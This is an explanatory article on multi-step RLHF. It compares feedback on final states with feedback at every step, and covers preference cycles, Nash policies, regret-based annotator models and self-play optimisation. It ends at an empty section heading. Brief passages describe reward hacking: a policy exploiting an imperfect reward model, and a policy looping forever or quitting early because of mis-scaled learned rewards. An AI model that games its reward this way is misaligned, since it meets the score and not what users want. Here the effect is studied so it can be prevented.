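# Feedback on Final States versus Feedback at Every Step in Multi-Step Alignment

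## What is multi-step alignment, and where does feedback enter?

Aligning a language model means training it so that its output matches what people want. In one widely used family of methods, a judge picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes similar outputs more likely. Multi-step alignment extends this to tasks in which a model makes many decisions in sequence, such as a conversation with several exchanges, a long mathematical argument, or a job that requires search engines and other software. The judge can give feedback on only the final result or on each step.

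### One prompt, one answer

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer collects prompts, has a model write two answers to each, and asks judges to mark the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score any answer, and finally adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for later recipes, training the reward model used 33,000 prompts and the final stage used 31,000, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

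Classical reinforcement learning involves long sequences of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Lambert explains that ordinary RLHF has no such sequence because the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt, and the score applies to the answer as a whole. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, where one pull has no effect on the next. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it as a degenerate decision process with a single step.

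A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers fit the reward model as if the whole answer were one action, but then run an optimisation that works token by token. So even the one-step problem contains a multi-step problem. The one-step view fails more plainly in a conversation, because a question the model asks in the first turn shapes what the user writes in the second, and nobody can tell how good the question was until the user has replied.

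### The decision process

The usual mathematical description of such tasks is the finite-horizon Markov decision process. At step $h$ the process is in a state $s_h$ and the model takes an action $a_h$. A transition rule $f(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. After $H$ steps, the horizon, the episode ends in a final state $s_{H+1}$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and here it is the language model itself. The whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. If $\nu_1$ is the distribution from which the first state comes, a trajectory has probability

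$$p_\pi(\tau) = \nu_1(s_1) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\, f(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h).$$

Training changes only the factors $\pi$. Proofs often use the occupancy measure $d_h^\pi(s,a)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$.

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, fit three kinds of language task into this scheme.

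| Task | State | Action | Horizon $H$ | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer | Prompt and the tokens so far | One token | Number of tokens | Old text plus the token |
| Chain of reasoning | Problem and the reasoning so far | One reasoning step | Number of reasoning steps | Old text plus the step |
| Conversation | Everything up to the user's latest message | The model's reply | Number of turns | Old text plus the reply and the user's next message |

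When each action is a token or a reasoning step, the transition is deterministic. The next state is the current text with the new token or step appended, and all the randomness comes from the policy. A developer can therefore return to any point in the text and sample as many continuations from there as the budget allows.

A conversation is different because another party writes part of the next state. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) consider a problem truly multi-turn when tokens the model does not control come between its turns. When a model works with software, the software takes the user's place. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the model issues the command "go south" and the game returns a line about a garden. The guide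 notes that this line describes only part of the game's true state, so the model has to act on incomplete information. Returning to an earlier state is also harder because, as Zhang (2026) warns in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, feeding an old transcript back into a model does not reset the outside environment.

Horizons vary widely. Zhang puts an answer to a grade-school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The horizon there is about 64 if a step is a turn and about 131,000 if a step is a token, so any claim about how difficulty grows with $H$ has to specify the unit.

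### What the judge's preferences look like

Theorists call the source of comparisons a preference oracle. It takes two options and returns 1 if the first is better and 0 if not. People disagree with one another, and one person may answer differently on different days, so theorists use the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that the oracle ranks $y$ above $y'$. The probability of the opposite ranking, $\mathcal{P}(y' \succ y)$, is one minus that.

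The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every option has a hidden score $r$ and that

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers scored 0, log 2 and log 9. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2 and 9, so the top answer beats the bottom one with probability 9/(9+1), or 90%, and the middle answer beats the bottom one with probability 2/(2+1), or 2/3. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all three would not change them.

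For a trajectory, Rafailov and colleagues replace the single score with the sum of the rewards at all its steps. If the sums of two trajectories differ by log 9, the one with the higher sum is preferred with 90% probability, whether the difference arose at one step or built up over fifty. A comparison of whole trajectories therefore provides information about the total reward but not, on its own, about how that total is divided among the steps.

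Scores put answers in order, but a group's preferences may not have a consistent order. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters who are each consistent. From best to worst, one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. A general preference is a preference probability that doesn't assume hidden scores, so it can represent such cycles.

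How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring ties, some score can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if there is no cycle. This holds for every kind of score, not just Bradley–Terry's. Cycles are fairly rare with three answers. In a simulation over all possible mixtures of rankings in a population, about 6% produced one. With many answers, cycles become almost certain, because the probability of having none shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. That second result assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random. The simplest version makes all rankings equally likely, which is unrealistic for raters with shared tastes, but Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion when some answers are more popular than others within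 fixed limits. A cycle among bad answers would also do little harm to a policy that never writes them.

AI judges also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and more with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They were generally more common when the competing models were close in quality. Both judges are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but a judge still faces close contests late in training, when a policy competes with slightly different versions of itself.

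Without scores there is no "highest-scoring answer" to aim for, and researchers borrow a goal from game theory. Let $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that output drawn from policy $\pi$ beats output drawn from $\pi'$. The Nash policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent. A policy playing against its own copy wins half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than one half, and the Nash policy guarantees exactly that. In the example with three raters, a policy that always answers A loses two times in three to one that always answers C. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time wins half its contests against any opponent. Mixing is not always necessary. Liu and colleagues showed that, again barring ties, a Nash policy can stick to one answer exactly when that answer beats every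 other by a majority, and such a winner can exist even if the remaining answers form a cycle.

### Values, credit and the reference model

To improve a policy, a training method needs to know which actions to make more likely. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect from step $h$ onwards if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions that the policy might take there, and the advantage is the difference:

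$$A_h^\pi(s,a) = Q_h^\pi(s,a) - V_h^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and that from some half-finished solution the policy reaches the correct answer 40% of the time. If a particular next line raises this to 70%, the line has a Q-value of 0.7 and an advantage of 0.3. Both numbers depend on the policy as well as the line, since a clever substitution has a low Q-value if the model cannot finish the calculation. The Bellman equation relates Q-values at neighbouring steps by setting the Q-value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. When the feedback is a preference instead of a reward, defining the Q-value also requires a second policy for comparison.

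Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a good or bad result. Exact advantages would solve this problem, but developers have to estimate them from a limited number of episodes. Some popular methods do little to distinguish between steps. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, compares their rewards, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Zhang calls this crude but workable for shorter trajectories. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at the third turn of a long task, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

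Most methods also hold the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own output, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would rarely write. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The KL penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting into strange text that an imperfect reward model happens to score highly.

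Lang and colleagues proved that the divergence between two policies over whole trajectories equals the expected sum of their divergences at the individual states. The penalty therefore acts at every step, even when the judge gives feedback only once, but it does not measure quality.

The other effect is on the goal. Munos and colleagues return to the answers with scores 0, log 2 and log 9, and suppose that a policy must give the worst answer twice the probability of the best. A strong KL penalty can impose nearly the same restriction. Under this restriction, the highest average score, about 0.73, comes from choosing the worst answer two times in three and the best one time in three. Always choosing the middle answer scores only 0.69, yet it beats that policy with probability 50/99, just over half. Maximising a score and maximising the chance of winning can therefore lead to different policies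 even where the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

### The end, or every step

Feedback can enter this process in two places. Final-state feedback is a judgement on $s_{H+1}$, the episode's last state. In the token-level version in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token gets a reward of zero until the marker that ends the answer, which gets the score for the whole answer. *SAPO* (2026), a method for training agents over several turns, also uses an outcome reward given when the episode ends. Per-step feedback adds a judgement at each $h$ from 1 to $H$.

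Lang and colleagues argue for waiting until the final state to give feedback. A chatbot that lacks the information to answer well may do better to ask the user for details, but a rater who sees only that turn cannot know whether the question will lead to a better answer. Wu and colleagues argue for judging every step, saying that this helps a model learn which steps were right or wrong. They also want good early turns to count in their own right, and their objective adds up the probability of being preferred at each step.

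Summing the preferences across turns can reverse the result of final-state feedback. Suppose two policies each hold a conversation of three turns. Judges prefer the first policy's conversation so far with probability 0.9 at each of the first two turns, but with probability 0.4 at the end. The first policy loses 0.4 to 0.6 under final-state feedback, but wins 2.2 to 0.8 under the sum, so the step judgements have changed the goal. If each judgement instead accurately estimated how much a step raises the chance of a good ending, the judgements would add information about the goal that final-state feedback already sets. How often a method collects judgements therefore doesn't determine what it optimises.

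The other question is how much data a method needs. Comparing two final states yields one yes-or-no answer, however long the conversations are. Judging every turn yields up to $H$ answers per pair of conversations, each of which someone must supply. The theoretical results also use different reward scales. The total reward is at most 1 when only the ending counts but can reach $H$ when rewards are added across steps, so an error of 0.1 on the first scale corresponds to $0.1H$ on the second. The scales must be matched before working out how many more episodes a developer must collect when the only judgement comes at the end.

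## What exactly does the judge compare?

A judge can compare two finished conversations, two unfinished ones, or two possible replies to the same message. Researchers call the result a preference in all three cases, but the kind of comparison used in training may affect how the policy behaves.

### Four kinds of comparison

Lang and colleagues compare final states. Two episodes start from the same prompt, and the judge prefers the first ending with probability $\mathcal{P}(s_{H+1} \succ s'_{H+1})$. Averaging over the episodes that two policies produce gives the chance that one policy beats the other:

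$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s_{H+1} \sim \pi,\; s'_{H+1} \sim \pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(s_{H+1} \succ s'_{H+1})\big].$$

The result of the comparison lies between 0 and 1, however many steps the episodes have. It is not derived from a hidden score, so preferences can form cycles, and the goal is therefore the Nash policy.

Whole trajectories are the objects of comparison in one of two set-ups that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse. Each step earns a hidden reward $r(s_h, a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with the totals as scores:

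$$\mathcal{P}(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + e^{R(\tau')}}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h).$$

Scoring trajectories in this way rules out cycles among them.

Wu and colleagues compare prefixes, meaning conversations up to a certain point. Write $x_h = (s_h, a_h)$ for everything up to and including the model's reply at step $h$. Two policies each hold their own conversation from the same opening prompt, the judge compares the two prefixes after every step, and the objective adds up the win probabilities:

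$$J(\pi, \pi') = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{P}(x_h \succ x'_h)\big].$$

At each step the two policies' win probabilities add up to 1, so over an episode of $H$ steps their totals add up to $H$, and a policy compared with itself gets $H/2$. After the first turn, the two conversations have usually diverged, so the judge may be comparing replies to different user messages.

In the other set-up of Zhu and colleagues, the judge looks at one state and two actions that the model could take there:

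$$\mathcal{P}(a \succ a' \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)}}{e^{Q^*(s,a)} + e^{Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best possible policy, which is the expected total reward from taking the action and then acting optimally. This kind of judge compares two replies by the rewards they can lead to, so a reply that looks unhelpful can win if it leads to better results later. A single-step episode has no later steps, so this formula and the trajectory formula agree.

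### What a final-state judge can see

In a conversation, the final state is the full transcript, so a judge comparing final states can read every turn. Comparing trajectories is then a special case of comparing final states, in which the judge decides by adding up rewards for the steps in the transcript. In a board game, the judge would see only how the game ended, because the last position doesn't record every earlier move.

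What the judge can see depends on how the developer defines the state. For a model that uses software tools, Lang and colleagues suggest defining the state as the user's request plus a summary of the results so far. That summary could omit a reckless or wasteful tool call, in which case the final-state judge would not see it.

A final-state judge who sees full transcripts could even apply the summed objective. Suppose the judge picks one of the $H$ turns at random, ignores everything after it in both transcripts, and chooses the conversation that was better up to that point. The first policy then wins with probability $J(\pi, \pi')/H$. Dividing by $H$ doesn't change which policy is best, so this single judgement at the end of the episode sets the same goal as a judgement at every step. The two approaches differ in what the judge scores, though the judge can read the same text in both.

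A judge can overlook a step even when it is in the transcript. Two forty-turn transcripts are a lot to read, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations as often impractical.

### More information about the same goal

Even if the goal is fixed and all that matters is which ending the judge prefers, step feedback can still help with credit assignment. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that when these pairs are whole trajectories, DPO shares GRPO's weakness of giving every action the same supervision.

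Trajectories sampled from the same prompt can be in very different states by turn $k$, as *RTPO* (2026) explains, so sampling more of them is of limited help. A good result may reflect a strong start or later luck, and comparing results doesn't isolate what the model did at turn $k$. The comparison becomes fair if all the trajectories share the same state at that turn. The difference between one trajectory's result and the group's average then estimates the advantage of its action, apart from a factor of $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the size of the group. This factor arises because the average includes the result being compared with it. With eight trajectories the factor is 7/8, which shrinks every estimate in the same proportion and doesn't change their order.

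Step feedback used in this way speeds up learning without changing what the policy should learn. Whether a scheme has this property depends on its formula. With unlimited data, the best policy under the step scores must also be the best policy under the final verdict. One construction that guarantees this rewards the policy at each step with the change $\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is any estimate of how promising a state is. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$. If $\Phi$ matches the judge's verdict at the end, the total is that verdict minus a constant that the policy cannot influence. Errors in the intermediate estimates may slow learning, but they don't affect the total.

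### A different goal: the clarifying question

The objective of Wu and colleagues adds up the win probabilities themselves, not the changes between them, so the probabilities from earlier turns do not cancel out. In an invented example, a user sends an ambiguous request to an assistant that has two turns. The assistant can ask a clarifying question and then answer (ASK), or answer at once and revise on the second turn (DIRECT). After turn one, judges prefer ASK with probability 0.3, since it has not produced an answer yet. After turn two, they prefer ASK with probability 0.65, because its answer fits what the user wanted.

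| What counts | ASK | DIRECT | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 0.65 | 0.35 | ASK |
| Turn one alone | 0.30 | 0.70 | DIRECT |
| Sum over both turns | 0.95 | 1.05 | DIRECT |
| Sum of changes, starting from 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.15 | ASK |

If these are the only two policies, the Nash policy always asks under final-state feedback and always answers at once under the summed objective. Dividing the sums by the number of turns puts them on the same scale as the final-state verdict. On that scale, DIRECT wins by 0.525 to 0.475, a narrower margin than ASK's 0.65 to 0.35 win at the end. The last row uses the same two judgements as the sum, but adds up the changes in ASK's score, a drop from 0.5 to 0.3 and a rise from 0.3 to 0.65. This reproduces the final verdict even though the judgement after turn one favoured DIRECT.

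In general, let $p_h$ be the probability that judges prefer policy A to policy B after step $h$, and treat the judgement after the last step as the final verdict. Final-state feedback favours A when $p_H > 1/2$, and the sum favours A when the $p_h$ add up to more than $H/2$. If A wins at the end, the sum reverses the result exactly when

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_h\right) > p_H - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

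The left side is A's accumulated deficit before the last step, and the right side is its lead at the end. For ASK, the deficit is 0.2 and the lead is 0.15. A reversal is impossible if the same policy leads at every step.

Longer conversations make reversals easier. With ten turns and the same final lead of 0.15, A has the lower sum if it trails by an average of 0.017 over the first nine turns, which means winning about 48.3% of those comparisons. A developer could compensate by giving the last judgement extra weight, but the weight needed depends on the task. In the two-turn example, a weight above 4/3 restores ASK. If A trailed by 0.1 at each of nine earlier turns, the last judgement would need a weight above 6.

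### Should early turns count in their own right?

Lang and colleagues wouldn't collect the judgement after turn one, since a rater at that point can't see what the question leads to. In another of their examples, a seller opens with a price that seems far too high. Judged alone, the opening looks like a mistake, but it may be part of a strategy that raises the final sale price. They warn that preferences collected on such intermediate actions could introduce "destructive biases".

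They mainly criticize an approach that treats each turn as a separate one-turn problem. In the example, that approach would compare 0.3 with 0.7 after turn one and train the assistant not to ask. Wu and colleagues use an objective that also credits ASK for its effect on turn two. This reduces the margin against ASK from 0.4 to 0.1, but ASK still loses. To save computation in their language-model experiments, they estimated the value of a reply from the preference at the current turn alone, so only the 0.3 would count at turn one.

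Wu and colleagues defend step judgements with two cases. In the first, a user asks three largely unrelated questions. Comparing different first answers is a better way to improve the first answer than comparing whole conversations, where the quality of the second and third answers adds noise. This is a good argument for such conversations. A user who wants every question answered well has a goal that is a sum over turns, so step judgements add information and hardly change the goal. The argument doesn't apply to the clarifying question, where the second reply depends on what the assistant learned from the first.

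The other case is a mathematical solution that contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer. Feedback based only on the answer cannot distinguish it from a solution with the same answer and no errors, whereas a judge comparing the two middle steps would prefer the correct one. However, this is a better objection to checking answers than to final-state feedback in general, since a judge who reads the full transcript can also mark the wrong step down. That judge could still easily miss one bad line in a very long solution. For tasks such as mathematics, where the final answer matters most, Wu and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the final judgement alone or to average it with the intermediate ones.

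Which side is right about ASK depends on what the 0.3 measures. If judges mark the question down only because it isn't an answer, while users don't mind it and are happy with the result, then the judgement after turn one is a poor predictor of user satisfaction. Adding it to the objective would then move the assistant away from what users want, as Lang and colleagues fear.

If users instead find the question tiresome, the early judgement reflects real annoyance, and Wu and colleagues have a reason to count it. Whether they should add it to the final verdict is less clear, because a judge who reads the whole transcript may already have included the annoyance in the 0.65, and the sum would then count it twice. The early judgement is most useful if some users leave after turn one, because the final verdict misses them if judges see only the conversations that reached turn two.

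### Reward so far, or quality of the decision?

An annotator who compares two unfinished conversations may be judging how much good each conversation has already done or how well the assistant has acted in each. Researchers have formalised both criteria, usually for a segment, which is any stretch of a trajectory.

Under the partial-return model, the annotator compares the sums of the rewards inside the two segments. It is the same formula as for whole trajectories, applied to a part. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as an alternative. The regret of a segment $\sigma$ is the amount of expected reward that its actions threw away compared with the best available ones:

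$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Each term is the advantage under the best policy, $A^*(s_t, a_t)$, with the sign reversed. A perfect action adds nothing to regret and any other action adds something. The annotator then tends to prefer the segment with less regret:

$$\mathcal{P}(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma) - \text{regret}(\sigma')}}.$$

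Partial return and regret can rank the same behavior differently. For example, a robot might lose one point per move until it reaches a goal. It loses two points whether it makes two moves towards the goal or two moves away, so partial return ranks the two pairs of moves equally. But the moves away leave the robot two squares further from the goal than it started, so the whole journey takes four moves more than necessary. Those moves have a regret of 4, while the moves towards the goal have a regret of 0.

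In another example from Knox and colleagues, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a near-certain crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has been penalised so far, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but the partial return is excellent if the ticket wins. Because luck can have this effect, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats change in expected return as a separate model. This change is the reward collected in the segment plus the value of the state where the segment ends, minus the value of the state where it began. When transitions are deterministic, it equals regret with the sign reversed. In a conversation, the user's reply depends partly on chance, so a vague question that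 happens to draw a detailed response would score well on change in expected return but still have high regret.

When two actions start from the same state, $V^*$ is the same for both and cancels, so the action comparison of Zhu and colleagues is the regret model applied to segments of one step. Partial return and regret also give the same result when two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. Complete solutions to a mathematics problem meet those conditions, so it makes no difference which model annotators follow when comparing them. The choice of model matters for unfinished work, which most step feedback concerns.

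The partial-return and regret models predict different preferences between ASK and DIRECT. If only the final result is rewarded, both conversations have a partial return of zero after turn one, so annotators who compare partial returns would split evenly. Annotators who compare regret would favour ASK, provided they could see that the question leads to a better answer. A preference of 0.3 therefore means that annotators either value something in the first turn itself or have misjudged the decision.

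The available evidence favours regret as a description of how people compare segments. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people in a grid-world task and found that regret predicted them better than partial return. The reward functions learned under the regret model also produced policies better aligned with people's preferences. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Partial return lacks this guarantee in several situations, including when each segment is a single step. The partial return is then just the immediate reward, so comparisons provide no information about how much later rewards should count.

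A grid world is very different from a legal question or a long proof. The regret model assumes that annotators recognise the best action, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true where people have less expertise.

Training and interface design may also influence which kind of preference people express, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in three ways. Showing people the computed partial return or regret of each segment brought their choices close to whichever model the researchers wanted. Training people to apply one of the models did the same. In a follow-up with a new task, however, the trained participants no longer conformed to one of the models, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models in some settings.

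The same annotators may produce different datasets when asked "Which reply is more helpful?" than when asked "Which reply makes a good outcome more likely?", but developers can't rely on a change of wording to produce the dataset they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction has mattered little for language models so far, because most of the preference data used to train them compares single replies in one-step tasks, where the preference models are equivalent.

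### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most training software assumes that annotators judge by partial return. If they actually judge by regret, the software fits the wrong model to their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fitted function is then an estimate of the advantage $A^*$, because the regret formula has $A^*$ where the partial return formula has the reward $r$ and is otherwise the same. The developer then uses this estimate as if it were a reward.

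If the advantage is estimated perfectly, mistaking it for a reward does not change which policies are best. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The highest total that any policy can collect is therefore zero, and only a policy that always takes a best action collects it. Using the advantage as a reward is the construction described earlier, applied to the original reward with $V^*$ as the estimate of how promising a state is.

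However, the reinforcement learning that follows is unnecessary, because the policy could pick the action with the highest advantage. In simulations on 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward, but that picking the action with the highest estimated advantage, without further learning, did even better.

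Imperfect estimates cause a more serious problem. When annotators compare segments of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's score does not change the comparison, so the data do not determine that constant. The best action in a state may get a score of +0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero. This is harmless if every episode has the same length, but if the policy can decide when to stop, a positive error rewards it for continuing and a negative error rewards it for finishing early.

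Knox and colleagues tested this prediction using loops, stretches of an episode that return to the state where they began. If some loop has a positive total score, a policy can repeat it forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the policy does best to end the episode. Over 1,080 simulated runs, the sign of the best loop's total strongly predicted whether treating the advantage as a reward would help or hurt. A partial remedy is to include comparisons in which an episode has already ended and every further step earns zero. This moved the scores of the best actions closer to zero, but not all the way. A computer following the regret model generated all the preferences in these experiments, so the results show what happens when that model is right but don't measure how often it is. A conversation cannot loop, since each turn adds text to the state, but the errors still accumulate.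 A surplus of 0.1 per turn adds up to 3 points over thirty turns and only half a point over five.

Knox and colleagues also use their result to reinterpret how developers trained systems such as InstructGPT and Llama 2. Annotators compared single replies, and training then maximised each reply's score without regard to later turns, even though such assistants can hold long conversations. This would be short-sighted if the scores were rewards, but if annotators were judging the quality of the decision, the scores are advantages, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right way to account for later turns.

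On this reading, comparing replies turn by turn need not discourage clarifying questions. An annotator who correctly foresaw how the two conversations would end would prefer ASK with probability 0.65 after the first turn, and training on that judgement alone would teach the assistant to ask. Lang and colleagues' case against turn-level feedback then rests on how hard such forecasts are. The regret model adds another difficulty because it scores each action by how an ideal assistant would continue. If the actual assistant tends to ignore the details that users supply, an annotator who imagines an ideal one will overrate the clarifying question.

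## How does a policy learn when only the final state is judged?

Judges who see a whole conversation don't have to predict its outcome. The difficulty shifts to the training algorithm, which has to derive guidance for every turn from a single verdict. Theorists began by showing that known algorithms could already do much of this.

### Reducing preferences to known problems

A reduction converts a new problem into an old one, so that existing algorithms and proofs apply. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) starts with a judge who follows a hidden reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A converter between this judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm keeps a list of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the converter uses each function on the list to calculate how much better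 that trajectory is than one fixed trajectory. If the functions all give roughly the same difference, the converter returns it without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the two trajectories many times, and the converter calculates the reward difference from the share of wins. Under Bradley–Terry, a share of 73% means a difference of 1.

With this converter, the algorithm needs no more episodes than it would if it received the rewards directly, provided it tolerates small errors in them. The number of judgements depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how many episodes the algorithm runs.

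The bound on judgements also contains a factor $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into win probabilities. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry slope never falls below about 0.2. If they can reach 10, the slope can fall to about 0.000045, because the judge almost always prefers the better trajectory whether it leads by 9 points or 10. This makes $1/\kappa^2$ about 19 million times larger. The factor grows exponentially with the range of total rewards, though Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could avoid this growth.

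A judge who never makes a mistake causes a related problem. Suppose the judge always prefers ending 1 to ending 2 and ending 2 to ending 3. A safe action leads to ending 2, and a gamble leads to ending 1 or ending 3 with equal probability. Wang and colleagues use this case to show that comparisons may not determine the best action, since they don't reveal whether ending 2 is almost as good as ending 1 or almost as bad as ending 3. Under general preferences, the comparisons are enough to rank the two actions as tied, because the gamble beats the safe action exactly half the time.

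For general preferences, the goal is the Nash policy, which Wang and colleagues call the von Neumann winner. They set up a game in which two players each act in a separate copy of the original task without seeing the other. The payoff is the probability that the judge prefers the first player's trajectory, and an equilibrium of this game gives a Nash policy for the original task. Because the payoff may depend on everything that happened in both copies, a player may have to remember its whole history. Wang and colleagues handle this case with methods for games in which players see only part of the state.

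Final-state preferences are easier to handle. If the opponent's policy $\pi'$ stays fixed, each final state $s$ has a definite probability of winning, $\mathcal{P}(s \succ \pi')$, which can serve as an ordinary reward at the last step. But the opponent is also learning, so the rewards change from one episode to the next. Algorithms already existed for adversarial Markov decision processes, where the transition rule stays the same but rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. Wang and colleagues run two such algorithms for one episode each and have the judge compare the final states. The winner receives a reward of 1, the loser 0, and all earlier steps earn nothing.

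These algorithms come with a guarantee on their regret, the total reward they lose over $K$ episodes compared with the best fixed policy. (Annotators may compare segments by a different quantity that is also called regret.) If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and the averaged policies of two such learners approach a Nash policy. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, about $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, to find a policy that no opponent beats with probability above $1/2 + \epsilon/2$.

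For conversations, this bound is far too large to be useful. The final state is the full transcript, so ten possible messages per side over five turns give $10^{10}$ final states, and the bound squares that number. Wang and colleagues also give a bound for tasks described by $d$ numerical features. It does not contain $S$, but it is about $d^7H^{14}/\epsilon^7$ episodes, so doubling the horizon multiplies the number of episodes by 16,384.

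### One policy playing itself

Wang and colleagues left open whether a standard single-player algorithm could find the Nash policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come close with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which trains only one policy, although the reward changes as the policy learns. Because the game is symmetric, two players who start with the same policy and apply the same update still have the same policy after every round, so the second player is redundant. In practice, the developer samples several trajectories from the policy, has the judge compare them, and rewards each trajectory with the fraction of its comparisons that it wins.

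After $T$ rounds, the average of all the policies so far is within

$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{T}}$$

of a Nash policy. Swamy and colleagues score preferences from −1 to 1, so an error on their scale is half as large in terms of win probability. With ten turns and 100 possible replies, reducing the error to 0.1 on the probability scale takes about 740,000 rounds. Each round assumes exact knowledge of how every action would fare against the current policy, so a round can cost far more than an episode. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but this bound also grows with the number of possible policies.

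The guarantee covers the average of the policies produced during training because the latest policy may never settle. When judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can cycle from A to C to B and back to A, while its long-run average approaches choosing each a third of the time. To use the average, a developer would have to store every past policy and pick one at random for each conversation, which takes a lot of storage with large language models. Swamy and colleagues' practical version instead keeps the policy that does best in validation.

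That version also divides a trajectory's reward equally among its $H$ steps. The total stays the same, so the best policies do too, but the equal division doesn't indicate which steps mattered. The reinforcement learning algorithm still has to learn that by comparing many trajectories.

### From one verdict to a target for every turn

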